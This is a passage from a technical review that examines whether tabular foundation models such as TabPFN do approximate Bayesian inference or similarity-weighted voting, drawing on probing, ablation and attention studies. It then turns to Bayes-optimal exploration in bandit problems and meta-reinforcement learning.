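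When McCarter repeated both points up to 64 times, TabPFN's predictions did not visibly change. A Bayesian predictor that treated the copies as independent observations would normally become more confident, because 64 green labels in one place are stronger evidence than one. The result favors the smoother, whose weighted vote would not change because both colors gain votes in the same proportion.

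But repeating only the red point made red more probable on the left and green more probable on the right. If each point cast a vote, the extra red votes would make green less probable everywhere. McCarter calls this effect bizarre and leaves open whether it was optimal for the training data. Exact copies may also be so rare in the synthetic tables that training hardly shaped the response to them. Version 2 adds a fingerprint to each row so that the network can tell copies apart, but its curves in the same experiments were bumpier.

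McCarter gave TabPFN one two-dimensional example of each class. A single forward pass divided the plane into nonsensical regions. Averaging 32 passes, with the columns and classes in different orders, produced regions much like those of a nearest-neighbor classifier. A Bayesian predictor could easily draw similar borders when it has one example per class and no reason to favor any class, so this test does little to show which of the two TabPFN resembles.

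Critics had suggested that TabPFN's benchmark results came from overfitting to small public datasets. McCarter therefore tried it on a cancer dataset with 57 tissue samples and 22,283 gene measurements, far more than the 100 features the first version was designed for. TabPFN nearly matched logistic regression and beat XGBoost, a result that is hard to attribute to memorized benchmarks. On images of handwritten digits, it was competitive with few examples but came last with 300 and 1,000.

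### Structure that neighbors do not reveal

The clearest evidence against plain local averaging comes from the parity function. The parity of a row of zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. Changing any one entry changes the label, so in ten dimensions all ten of a row's closest possible neighbors have the opposite label, and averaging them gives the wrong answer. McCarter gave version 2 only 127 of the 1,024 possible rows, and with ensembling it predicted the label of a held-out row with more than 99 percent accuracy. He also tested it with all rows but one, but a model can pass that test by predicting whichever class is rarer in the rows it was given, because the missing row always belongs to that class. The network could still be averaging labels under some learned measure of similarity, but that measure would have to place rows with the same parity close together,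 and learning to do that is most of the work of computing parity.

Zhang and colleagues tested TabPFN version 2 on linear regression with 100 columns, of which between 1 and 30 affected the label. If the columns are independent and only 10 matter, the other 90 contribute nine tenths of the squared distance between two rows, so a smoother that weights all columns equally would mostly average over rows that differ in the relevant columns. When at most 10 columns mattered, version 2 tended to predict better than LASSO, a form of linear regression designed for data where few columns matter, even though LASSO had 1,000 extra rows for tuning.

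Zhang and colleagues also fitted a linear model to TabPFN's predictions to recover the coefficients. With 500 rows, 10 relevant columns and little noise, the squared bias of the relevant coefficients was 0.0004, compared with 0.0053 for LASSO, which shrinks its estimates toward zero. The variances were similar. Version 2 evidently used the labels to identify the relevant columns, which the Bayesian interpretation predicts and a smoother with fixed weights could not do.

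Version 2 also classified well when some training labels were wrong. In one experiment, two classes formed bell-shaped clouds in five dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the training labels at random. With at least 5,000 rows, version 2 came close to the best possible classifier. Nearest-neighbor voting can also tolerate such noise, but what makes it tolerant also makes it learn more slowly from clean labels. On clean labels, version 2 learned faster than both nearest neighbors and linear discriminant analysis, even though linear discriminant analysis assumes exactly this kind of cloud.

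The curves from TabPFN version 2 and Gaussian process regression looked similar, with subtle differences. On five real datasets, TabPFN's 95 percent intervals contained the true value 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 93.8 percent for the Gaussian process. This is good calibration, but a smoother could achieve it too.

When all 100 columns mattered equally, TabPFN version 2 did much worse than ordinary least squares, and more rows did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prior rarely produces such tables. Rarity alone would not explain the result, because an exact Bayesian predictor that gave these tables even a small prior probability would eventually learn from enough data. Either the prior practically excludes them, or the network does not follow Bayes' rule here.

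### Why more rows help, and where they stop helping

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) had already given a reason to expect errors that more data cannot remove. Nagler sets aside the Bayesian motivation and treats the trained network as a fixed formula that turns any table into a forecast. The first version of TabPFN was trained on tables of at most 1,023 rows, so nothing guarantees that it approximates Bayes' rule on larger ones. Its forecasts still kept improving as tables grew past that size, and Nagler wanted to explain why.

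A simple smoother illustrates the two kinds of error, bias and variance. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true probability of label 1 is x². To forecast at x = 0, the smoother averages all labels within 0.5. The true probability at x = 0 is 0, but the average probability in that window is 0.083, so the forecast has a bias of 0.083. With 100 rows, the forecast typically differs from 0.083 by about 0.04, and with 10,000 rows by about 0.004. More rows reduce this scatter, the variance, but not the bias. Reducing the bias requires a narrower window, and averaging only labels within 0.1 lowers it to 0.003.

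Nagler proved that attention makes the variance of the network's predictions shrink as the number of rows n grows. Attention weights add up to one, so each row's influence falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the variance falls at the same rate. This holds for any fixed setting of the network's weights.

Nagler proved that if a predictor's bias vanishes for a rich enough variety of tasks, the predictor must be local. This means that, with enough data, changing the labels of all distant rows almost arbitrarily would not affect the forecast. Ordinary attention is not local. Suppose a nearby row gets 20 times the weight of a distant one, but distant rows are 100 times as common. Together the distant rows then hold five sixths of the weight, and they keep that share however large the table becomes. The bias can still shrink within the range of table sizes used in training, because the network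 can learn to combine several attention heads well, but nothing makes it keep shrinking on larger tables.

The proof covers one layer, and Nagler expected deeper networks to behave similarly. He tested the first version of TabPFN on 500 simulated tables with five features and a wavy relationship between features and label. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n. The bias fell until about 1,000 rows, roughly the largest table size used in training, and then leveled off. When Nagler passed the network only the rows nearest to each query, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher.

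Later versions fit this account, though nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on them. Zhang and colleagues write that version 2's error seems to level off above 10,000 rows, which is its design limit, and that versions 2.5 and 3 have largely fixed this. Training on larger tables would delay the plateau but not remove it. TabPFN-3 also adjusts its attention according to the number of rows. Prior Labs adopted this to help the network generalize to large tables, but it could also meet Nagler's condition, because distant rows can lose their share of the weight if a nearby row's advantage grows with the table.

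On four datasets, TabPFN-3 kept the highest normalized score as the training set grew from 100,000 to a million rows. This score is relative to other methods, so it cannot show whether the bias is still falling.

### Telling the two readings apart

The Bayesian reading explains more of version 2's behavior on tables of the size it trained on, while Nagler's account explains more of its behavior on larger ones. The two accounts also address somewhat different questions, because a network could approximate Bayesian forecasts by taking a vote whose weights it computes from the whole table. Biloš and colleagues report that version 2's class probabilities closely follow such a vote.

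If TabPFN is approximately Bayesian, changing its prior should change its behavior predictably, and there are signs that it does. McCarter found no evidence that the first version could continue a repeating pattern. With more cycles in the data, its forecasts drifted toward 0.5. Version 2.5 handled ordinary sine waves but struggled with fast ones, so Prior Labs improved the waves in the synthetic data. The company reports that TabPFN-3 does well at all frequencies. It also added tasks with queries outside the range of the context, and shows TabPFN-3 extending a simple trend beyond the data, which tree-based methods generally cannot do. But the architecture changed at the same time, and a smoother retuned on new tasks would also behave differently, so these improvements don't establish that TabPFN is approximately Bayesian.

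A cleaner experiment would keep the architecture fixed and add linear tables in which every column affects the target to the training data. If the failure that Zhang and colleagues found disappeared, the prior was the cause. If the error still stopped falling beyond the table sizes used in training, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

Changing the labels of distant rows would test the readings on a single trained network. A Bayesian predictor should respond to the change if the context strongly suggests a straight line, because distant rows are then informative, and mostly ignore it if the context shows an irregular curve. A smoother with fixed weights would respond equally in both cases. If the network were trained on a simple prior containing only lines and Gaussian processes, one could also compare the size of its response with exact forecasts.

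Coherence tests like those of Klötergens and colleagues are less decisive, because even a good approximation to Bayes' rule might fail them by a small margin.

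## What has been found inside TabPFN and its rivals

Several groups have examined TabPFN's activations because its predictions don't show whether it approximates Bayes' rule or averages the labels of similar rows. In the broadest study, Biloš and colleagues compared version 2 of TabPFN with two rivals, TabICLv2 and Mitra, on 49 classification datasets. Their average accuracies are nearly equal (0.854 for TabPFN, 0.864 for TabICLv2 and 0.860 for Mitra). TabPFN and Mitra keep separate vectors for cells through 12 layers, while TabICLv2 first compresses each row into one vector and then compares the rows in a 12-layer transformer.

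Biloš and colleagues studied how each network turns its internal vectors into a prediction. They concluded that TabPFN and Mitra behave as if they take a weighted vote among the context rows, while TabICLv2 behaves as if it compares the query with an average for each class.

### Both rules on a three-row table

Suppose a network has reduced each patient in a table to a single number. The new patient's number is 6.5, and the context has three rows.

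| Patient | Number | Diagnosis | Distance from the new patient | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Sick | 5.5 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 5 | Healthy | 1.5 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 7 | Sick | 0.5 | 0.727 |

In the vote, each row's weight is proportional to e^(−distance), and the weights add up to one. The two sick patients have a combined weight of 0.73, so the predicted probability of sickness is 73 percent.

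The other rule first averages the patients in each class. The sick patients average 4 and the healthy one is at 5, so the new patient is 2.5 away from the sick average and 1.5 away from the healthy one. Applying the same formula to these two distances gives a probability of only 0.27 that the new patient is sick.

The real networks use vectors of hundreds of numbers, and those vectors already depend on the rest of the table. Most of the computation therefore goes into producing vectors for which such a simple rule gives good answers.

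### How well the vote describes TabPFN

Biloš and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 9 is the tenth of twelve. On all 49 datasets, TabPFN's attention between rows is narrowest at this layer. Its average entropy there matches attention spread evenly over about six rows, compared with about 23 rows at layer 0.

Each class's vote is the sum of the query's attention weights for that class at layer 9, averaged over the layer's six attention heads. These votes had an average correlation of 0.89 with the network's own probabilities. Votes from earlier layers matched much less well. Choosing the class with the largest vote at layer 9 gave an accuracy of 0.804, five percentage points below the network's own.

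The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. On an easy dataset, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so any accurate classifier's probabilities would correlate strongly with TabPFN's. Correlation also doesn't show whether one set of probabilities is consistently more extreme than the other.

Biloš and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on the attention at layer 9. When they made it uniform, so that every context row had the same weight, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, which is about as good as always guessing the most common class. TabPFN therefore needs selective attention at this layer, though that attention may carry more than labels. In a further test on ten datasets, disabling the feed-forward part of a layer reduced accuracy to 0.42. They conclude that attention at layer 9 is necessary but not sufficient.

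The vote describes TabPFN less well when there are many classes. The vote's average correlation with the network's probabilities was 0.93 for two classes, 0.88 for three to eight, and 0.80 for ten. With many classes, the feed-forward parts of the last three layers contribute part of the prediction that the vote doesn't capture.

The regression version of TabPFN spreads its attention more widely. Across ten datasets, the weighted average of the context labels had an average correlation of 0.75 with the model's predictions. Making the attention uniform reduced R² from 0.79 to 0.59, a much smaller loss than in classification.

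#### Where the weights come from

A simple nearest-neighbor method would compute the weights from distances between the original rows. In TabPFN, those distances explained only 17 percent of the variation in attention weights at layer 9 on the median dataset. Distances between the vectors at layer 8 explained 49 percent, and a similarity measure fitted to those vectors explained 61 percent. The earlier layers therefore compute much of the similarity that attention uses. The parity task from the previous section requires this because the closest rows in its original table have the wrong label.

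Biloš and colleagues offer their readout rules as simple, testable descriptions of how each network's outputs depend on its inputs, not as claims about internal computation. To count as faithful, a rule must have an accuracy within three points of the network's, among other criteria. They say Mitra's vote misses this standard because its average gap is 4.5 points. TabPFN's vote has a larger average gap, but it met the full standard on 40 of the 49 datasets.

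### Class averages in TabICLv2

For TabICLv2, Biloš and colleagues averaged the final vectors of the context rows in each class and assigned each query to the class with the nearest average. This rule had an accuracy of 0.854, one percentage point below that of the network. It was less accurate on vectors from earlier layers, with an accuracy of 0.735 on the vectors that enter the 12-layer transformer.

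The experiments do not establish class averages as the mechanism. A vote among the five nearest context rows, using the same final vectors, had an accuracy of 0.856 and matched the network's prediction for about 94 percent of queries. If each class's rows form a tight cluster, comparing the query with the cluster's center or with its nearest members will usually give the same answer.

A rule can also predict the same classes as the network without matching its probabilities, which matter more for a comparison with Bayes' rule. For the first version of TabICL, the class-average rule was about two points less accurate than the network, but its expected calibration error was 0.42, compared with 0.05 for the network. The rule uses a scale to convert distances into probabilities, and a poorly chosen scale could produce this error without changing the predicted class. No simple rule reproduced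 the predictions of the regression version of TabICLv2.

No single layer of the 12-layer transformer was critical in classification. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by less than three points, whereas making attention uniform in all twelve lowered it by 29. Disabling the last stage of the column-embedding network lowered accuracy by 28 points.

Nearest-neighbor voting has an accuracy of 0.77 on the original rows and 0.82 after the first layer of the 12-layer transformer. Biloš and colleagues argue from the second figure that the transformer is inefficient. But the entire network adds only about nine points to the accuracy on the original rows, and roughly half of that gain comes after the first layer.

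### Applying each rule to the other networks

If the networks form predictions differently, a rule that works for one should fail on another. Biloš and colleagues tested this by applying each rule to each network's internal vectors or attention weights. They call the test a transplant, although nothing is moved between the networks. The table shows the accuracies.

| Network | Its own output | Attention vote | Five nearest rows | Class averages | New linear readout |
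|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN version 2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.856 | 0.854 | 0.859 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.769 | 0.776 |

The large contrast between TabPFN and TabICLv2 shows that TabICLv2 gives context rows and queries of the same class similar final vectors, while TabPFN does not. The result for Mitra is less clear, because all four rules come within about nine points of its accuracy.

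TabPFN's query vectors may contain class structure despite its low scores. All the rules except the vote use the vectors of labeled context rows to interpret those of unlabeled queries. TabPFN's own output layers use only the query vectors, so training does not directly make the two kinds of vector comparable at the end of the network. A readout fitted to other unlabeled rows might score much higher.

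#### Attacks based on the rules

Biloš and colleagues also altered the context in ways meant to exploit each rule. One attack flips the labels of the 15 percent of context rows closest to the others, which should corrupt a vote. Another replaces each value with its rank in its column, so incomes of 10, 11 and 500 become 1, 2 and 3. This keeps the order but destroys the distances that a comparison with class averages depends on.

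On 24 datasets, flipping labels lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3. Replacing values with ranks lowered their accuracy by 8.0 and 10.1 points, respectively. Both attacks reduced accuracy more in these two networks than in an ordinary neural network refitted to the same altered data, as Biloš and colleagues had predicted.

However, the attacks hardly distinguish the vote from the class averages. Each attack damaged both networks by a similar amount, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Mitra also seems to vote, but it lost only 0.4 points under the rank attack because it already transforms columns by rank before processing them. The attacks do support the broader claim that all three networks depend on similarity between rows.

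### When the answer becomes readable

Biloš and colleagues fitted a linear probe to TabPFN's activations for the context rows and tested it on the query rows. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9, which suggests that TabPFN computes the class at a single layer.

At layer 0, the probe's accuracy was 0.31, well below the 0.50 from always guessing the most common class. A probe that found no information should not do so badly. The probe probably learned to read the labels that context rows carry inside the network, which fails on queries because they have none. If so, the jump at layer 9 marks where queries start to resemble labeled rows of the same class, and their class could have been readable earlier in some other form.

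Two other studies support this reading. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) examined six networks, including TabPFN versions 1, 2 and 2.5, on 49 binary classification tasks. They avoided the problem by fitting their probes only to rows whose labels the network had not received. They also trained a separate output module for each layer on synthetic tables. With these modules, every network could make good predictions from its early layers, while the original output module needed much later layers.

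Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, found a similar delay in version 2's regression model. On simple arithmetic tasks, a linear probe could recover the answer from unlabeled rows by layer 5, but the network's own output layers, when applied to intermediate activations, came close to the right answer only at about layer 7 or 8. The answer is therefore present before it is in a format the output layers can use. In TabPFN's classifier, the vote at layer 9 may partly convert an existing answer into that format, so the network may first work out the class earlier.

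#### Coefficients and products

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar also looked for the quantities that a step-by-step calculation would need. In one experiment, each table followed the rule z = αx + βy with its own coefficients α and β. They gave each table to TabPFN separately, combined the activations, and trained a probe to recover the coefficients. The probe fitted poorly even on its own training data, so TabPFN does not seem to store the coefficients in a common format across tables.

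They then merged the tables into one and added a column showing which pair of coefficients applied to each row. With this single context, probes recovered the coefficients well from about layer 6.

A probe can succeed without finding any coefficient that TabPFN has computed. For example, if the added column is 1 for rows with α = 2 and 2 for rows with α = 5, a probe that recognizes which group a row belongs to can output the matching number. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar think their successful probes probably relied on recognizing groups in this way. To rule this out, an experimenter could test the probe on coefficient pairs that were missing from its training data.

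The failure across tables is not conclusive either. The probe read the activations of many rows at fixed positions, but the values in those rows differed from table to table. TabPFN could encode the coefficients in a form that depends on those values, and a linear probe would miss it.

For tables that followed z = ab + c, a linear probe recovered the product ab in the middle layers, and its accuracy dropped at the last layer. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar interpret this as evidence that TabPFN follows the order of operations, multiplying first and then adding. But they also found that probes could recover z and c from the activations. If both are linearly readable, then so is ab, because it equals z − c, even if the network never computes the product as a separate step. The timing does not support their interpretation either, since the answer was already readable at layer 5.

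To test whether the forecast depends on the product ab, an experimenter could change ab from 6 to 10 along the direction the probe found, keep c at 1, and check whether the forecast moves from 7 to 11. The experimenter would have to intervene before the answer is readable, because a later intervention might just change the answer directly.

### Individual heads and neurons

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with one author in common, did use interventions. It examined the regression model of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention between columns. The targets in its two synthetic datasets were ab + c and the square of the sum of 50 columns.

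Removing any single head changed the predictions only slightly. On the first dataset, the largest change was 0.076 standard deviations, from removing head 2 in layer 0. Removing a head numbered 0 or 1 changed the predictions by at most about 0.015 standard deviations. On the second dataset, removing head 2 in layer 16 caused the largest change, 0.074 standard deviations.

The paper describes this as one dominant head whose most important layer shifts with the task. But each layer has its own weights, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 16 are different components with the same number. Even if head numbers were irrelevant, the top heads on two datasets would have the same number a third of the time.

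Patching activations from a normal run into one with altered inputs gave mixed results. On the 50-column dataset, restoring one head in layer 5 reversed 13 percent of the change in the prediction. Restoring some heads in later layers moved the prediction further from its normal value. Restoring every activation at a layer reversed almost all of the change, which is expected because this overwrites the network's entire state.

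Gupta, Kumar and colleagues also removed what they call the blocks for a, b and c. They report that a and b each accounted for nearly 40 percent of the prediction and c for 1 percent. These labels conflict with their own description of TabPFN-2.5. They write that the network expands three columns to seven, by adding a transformed copy of each and the row's fingerprint, and then groups them in threes, so no block would hold a alone. If the columns keep that order, the block labeled c contains only the fingerprint, which would explain why removing it made so little difference.

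#### An attempt at steering

Adding a fixed vector to a language model's activations can sometimes change its behavior. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues tried this on TabPFN-2.5. They took its average activation at layer 0 on tables built from the formula ab + c and subtracted the average on matching tables where b was zero. Adding this vector should have made the network treat a new table as if it contained a product. It had almost no effect on new samples at any strength, and random vectors also had almost none.

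TabPFN may work out each task afresh from its context through attention, without a fixed vector that represents the task. If so, it resembles the generalizing circuit in the Markov-chain transformers rather than the memorizing one, which had a task vector.

The experiment is weak evidence for this idea. The values of b were symmetric around zero, so the effects of positive and negative values would largely cancel in the average. The averaged vector was about 300 times smaller than the typical difference for a single sample, so steering could fail even if a task vector existed. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues call the finding preliminary because they tested only one task and one way of constructing the vector.

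#### Neurons linked to diagnoses

Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for single neurons in TabPFN version 2 that respond to only one concept. They used hospital emergency data with four outcomes to predict, and treated diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each neuron, they measured how strongly its activity was associated with each code, then computed what share of the total association belonged to a single code.

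This share never exceeded 0.73, where 1 would mean that the neuron was linked to only one code. The best match was statistically significant for two of the four outcomes, with one neuron linked to congenital malformations and the other to transport accidents. Most neurons were not specific to any code. These correlations concern what the network represents about patients and do not show how it infers a rule from the labeled rows.

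### Refinement from layer to layer

The best evidence on how the layers work together comes from Balef and colleagues, who skipped and repeated individual layers. Skipping an early layer usually hurt performance the most, while skipping a middle or late one often made little difference. Using their output modules, they saw performance drop right after a skipped layer and recover over the next few. Repeating a layer slightly improved some networks.

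This is roughly what we would expect from an iterative solver like those described for regression, where later steps shrink the error left by earlier ones. It would also happen if several layers held copies of the same information. The layers are not identical steps, since swapping two of them usually hurt performance, especially in TabPFN version 2.

These results seem to conflict with the test in which disabling a layer's feed-forward part made TabPFN's accuracy collapse, but the two studies removed different things and scored the results differently. Balef and colleagues used ROC-AUC, which measures whether a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. An intervention that lowered every positive-class probability by the same amount could sharply reduce accuracy and leave ROC-AUC unchanged.

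Balef and colleagues also trained three small networks from scratch. One had six layers, one had a single layer, and one applied a single layer up to six times. The repeated layer performed almost as well as six separate layers, with about a fifth of the parameters, while one layer used once did clearly worse. At this small scale, repeating one operation is therefore enough for good predictions. The experiment does not show whether a standard six-layer network learns to repeat one operation, or what the repeated layer refines.

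#### TabPFN-3

Findings about version 2 may not carry over to TabPFN-3, whose design is closer to that of TabICLv2. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) calls this design "compress-first". The final vote in TabPFN-3's classifier is part of its design, but how the network computes the weights for that vote still needs explaining.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports results for reduced versions of TabPFN-3 on eight medical datasets. A one-block version, which alters 23 of the network's 24 blocks, scored at most 0.009 below the full network on any dataset. An identity version, in which 23 blocks pass their input through unchanged, scored up to 0.077 below the full network, but slightly above it on one dataset. So the final comparison of rows seems to need little depth on these datasets. TabPFN-3 processes the columns and rows before that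 stage, so the results do not show that the whole computation is shallow.

### What the vote implies about Bayes' rule

Statisticians call a similarity-weighted vote "kernel regression", and it can give exactly the Bayesian answer. In the three-patient example, it does so if, under the prior, every new patient is a noisy copy of one of the three, each equally likely, and the probability of an error is proportional to e^(−distance). The weights 0.005, 0.268 and 0.727 are then the posterior probabilities that the new patient is a copy of each of the three, and 0.73 is the exact posterior predictive probability of sickness.

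The class-average rule is exact under a different prior. If sick patients are scattered around a known center at 4 and healthy ones around a known center at 5, with the same noise and equal numbers, the right forecast is 0.27. The form of the readout therefore doesn't show whether the model is doing approximate Bayesian inference or smoothing. The answer depends on whether the vectors and weights change with the context as the training prior requires.

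A plain vote gives the wrong probability when the columns carry no information. With three sick patients and one healthy one, equal weights give a forecast of 0.75, but the exact answer, as in the opening coin example, is 0.67. TabPFN's later layers could correct this error. If they do, the network's probabilities should be less extreme than the vote's when the context is small, and the gap should shrink as rows are added, a pattern that a correlation cannot detect.

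#### Dependence on labels and column order

The networks do not simply recall familiar benchmark tables. When Biloš and colleagues shuffled the context labels, TabPFN's accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.50 on ten datasets, and TabICLv2's fell to chance. Renumbering the classes made almost no difference to TabICLv2. A network that had memorized which rows belong to which class should have stayed accurate after the shuffling. These tests do not rule out other shortcuts, such as a general rule that works for common tables but does not account for rare kinds of structure.

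An exact Bayesian forecast does not depend on column order if the training prior treats all columns alike. Mitra meets this requirement by design. In the other two networks, reordering the columns changed accuracy by up to eight points. Setting one group of TabPFN's weights to zero removed its sensitivity to the order of column pairs without reducing its average accuracy, so this sensitivity was mostly an unwanted side effect.

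A network still needs a way to identify which values belong to the same column. One test dataset describes a balance scale by the weight and distance on each side. A network given only the four numbers, without their order, could not determine which way the scale tips. When Biloš and colleagues removed both mechanisms TabICLv2 uses to distinguish columns, the model did no better on similar synthetic data than guessing the most common class.

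#### Whether any of this is search

The vote gives each context row a score, and the scores determine the output. This comes close to the loose definition of internal search, except that the rows are evidence supplied by the user, not candidates generated by the network. Under the noisy-copy prior, each row also stands for a hypothesis, so the distinction between scoring evidence and scoring hypotheses is not sharp. TabPFN's actual prior contains far richer hypotheses, such as different causal graphs, and none of these studies found activations that represent competing hypotheses of that kind.

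None of them tested for search directly either, and no such test on a tabular network appears to have been published as of October 2026. One test could use a context in which two columns are identical and both match the label, followed by a query row where the columns disagree. The experimenter would have to intervene on activations that represent the two candidate rules and their scores, because the forecast alone could not reveal search here. The label could follow either column, so if the prior treats them alike, the exact forecast is 0.5. A similarity vote would give about the same answer, because the query row resembles each class in one column.

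## From Bayesian prediction to Bayes-optimal action

The networks described so far only predict, and their predictions don't affect the data they receive next, whereas an agent's actions do. A player who chooses one slot machine learns nothing about the machine next to it, so an action can be worth taking for the information it provides as well as for its immediate reward.

In a simple bandit problem, a player has two pulls to divide between two slot machines, called arms. The known arm pays 1 with probability 0.55. The unknown arm pays 1 with a fixed probability θ that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its first pull is worth 0.50 on average. Playing the known arm twice yields 1.10 on average.

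The player can do better by starting with the unknown arm. After a win, the coin formula values its next pull at 2/3, so the player stays. After a loss the next pull is worth only 1/3, and the player switches to the known arm. A win and a loss are equally likely, so the expected total is

0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108.

The player gives up 0.050 on the first pull but gains 0.058 on the second. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes expected reward under the prior, counting the value of information in this way.

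### Treating the belief as part of the state

The general version of this problem is a Bayes-adaptive decision problem. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it treats its belief about the environment as part of its state. Each action may yield a reward or move the agent, and it also changes that belief. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework to a 2002 thesis by Michael Duff.

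For a bandit with arms that win or lose, the belief is just the number of wins and losses on each arm. Let n stand for all these counts, and n′ for the counts after one more pull. The value of pulling arm a is

Q(a, n) = Σᵣ p(r | n, a) [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(a′, n′)],

where r is the reward, p(r | n, a) is its posterior predictive probability, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. After the last pull, Q is zero. In the two-pull example, with no discount, Q is 1.108 for the unknown arm and 1.10 for the known one. Bayesian prediction appears in this formula only as p. The rest is a calculation about future choices, and no forecaster needs it.

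A computer can solve the equation backward from the last pull, but the table of values grows quickly with the number of arms. With 20 pulls, 8,855 combinations of counts can occur before a pull if there are two unknown arms, and about 69 billion if there are ten.

#### Gittins indices

The statistician John Gittins avoided the large table by giving each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on that arm's own record. The index is the payout a known arm would need for a player to be indifferent between the two, if the player can switch to the known arm at any time. With two pulls left and no discount, the unknown arm's index is 5/9, or 0.556, because at that payout starting with either arm yields an expected total of 1.11. The known arm in the example pays slightly less, so the unknown arm is the better first choice.

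The index rises with the time left to use what the player learns. It is 0.50 with one pull left and 0.591 with three. If play continues forever with a discount factor of 0.95 per pull, it is about 0.76, so a patient player should prefer an arm with no record to one known to succeed three times in four.

Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal when the arms are independent, an arm changes only when pulled, and play continues forever with a constant discount. A player with ten identical-looking arms then needs only a table of the index for each record a single arm could have, instead of a table covering 69 billion combinations of records. The smaller table has 210 entries if no arm has been pulled more than 19 times.

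### Three ways to train on sampled tasks

Ortega and colleagues give three recipes for meta-training, which differ in what the network outputs and what the loss compares it with.

| Network | What it outputs | Training signal | Needs an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Probabilities of the next observation | Log loss on the observation | No |
| Thompson sampler | Probabilities of actions | Log loss on an informed expert's action | Yes |
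| Bayes-optimal agent | A value for each action | Reward | No |

#### Imitating an expert who knows the answer

Thompson sampling is a method from 1933 for choosing actions under uncertainty. The player draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. In the example, θ is above 0.55 with probability 0.45, so the player starts with the unknown arm 45 percent of the time.

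A network can learn to do this from log loss alone. During training, the program has access to θ and can compute the action an expert would take given θ. The network does not receive θ, so it minimizes this loss by outputting the posterior probability of each expert action, just as a predictor minimizes it by outputting the posterior predictive. Drawing actions from those probabilities is Thompson sampling.

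However, the network must not treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose it learned from recordings of the expert playing. In those recordings, a pull of the unknown arm always means that θ is above 0.55, and the expert never switches. A network that happened to pull the unknown arm would then treat that pull as evidence that the arm was good and keep pulling it, no matter how often it lost. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by letting the network choose the actions during training and using the expert only to supply the action the expert would have taken.

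Thompson sampling is optimal for the log loss on expert actions but not for reward. In the two-pull example it yields 1.074, less than ignoring the unknown arm would. Part of the shortfall comes from the second pull, where it still sometimes experiments even though no later pull can use the result. Ortega and colleagues note that drawing a new hypothesis at every step can make behavior unstable, and that updating the belief less often can help.

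*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee et al., 2023) develops this kind of training for transformers. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the optimal action in a query state, given a set of past interactions with the task. Although its training never rewarded exploration, the model explored when it gathered its own data and acted conservatively when it was given a fixed dataset. It also generalized to tasks outside its training distribution. The paper shows that the method can be viewed as posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, and proves that it can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its training data.

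*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places the method in a broader scheme where one algorithm collects the interactions and another supplies the actions to imitate. For the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the correct output given the data does not depend on which algorithm collected them. Recordings of an informed expert violate this condition, because the expert's choice of arm reveals what the expert knew.

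These results extend the earlier account of PFNs to actions. The network is still a predictor trained on samples from a prior, and it explores only because its predictions of the expert's action are uncertain. It never learns to take an action whose only use is to gain information, because an expert that already knows the answer never takes one.

#### Learning from reward

No expert is available to demonstrate Bayes-optimal actions, because the best action depends on what the agent does not know. Ortega and colleagues therefore improve the policy gradually during meta-training. The network estimates the value of each action, and training moves this estimate toward the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action. The agent acts almost randomly at first, then becomes steadily more likely to choose the action with the highest estimate.

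In the two-pull example, the network would first learn the value of the second pull, which is 0.667 from the unknown arm after a win and 0.55 from the known arm after a loss. The training target for pulling the unknown arm first is then 1 + 0.667 after a win and 0 + 0.55 after a loss, which averages to 1.108. Training carries out the same backward calculation that solves the Bayes-adaptive equation, but over many episodes, and stores the result in the weights.

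Reward-trained agents with memory go back to two papers from 2016, *RL²* by Duan, Schulman and colleagues and *Learning to reinforcement learn* by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. Researchers now use the name RL² for the general method. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, a recurrent network receives the current observation, its previous action and the resulting reward, and training adjusts the weights to increase total reward across many tasks. This slow training of the weights produces a faster learning procedure that runs in the network's recurrent state.

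### How close trained agents come on bandits

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether such agents become Bayes-optimal on four bandit tasks, each with two arms and 20 pulls per episode. In one task, both arms had uniform priors over their probability of reward. In another, one arm's prior was weighted toward high probabilities and the other's toward low ones. The other two tasks drew rewards from normal distributions with unknown means. The networks were LSTMs with a state of 512 numbers, trained for 100 million steps, ten times as many as the study's predictors.

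Mikulik and colleagues compared the networks with a policy that always pulled the arm with the highest Gittins index, and the two earned virtually the same reward. Ten training runs differed from one another early on, then converged on similar behavior. Play approached the optimum earlier in training at some stages of an episode than at others. The networks also continued to play well in episodes extended to 30 pulls.

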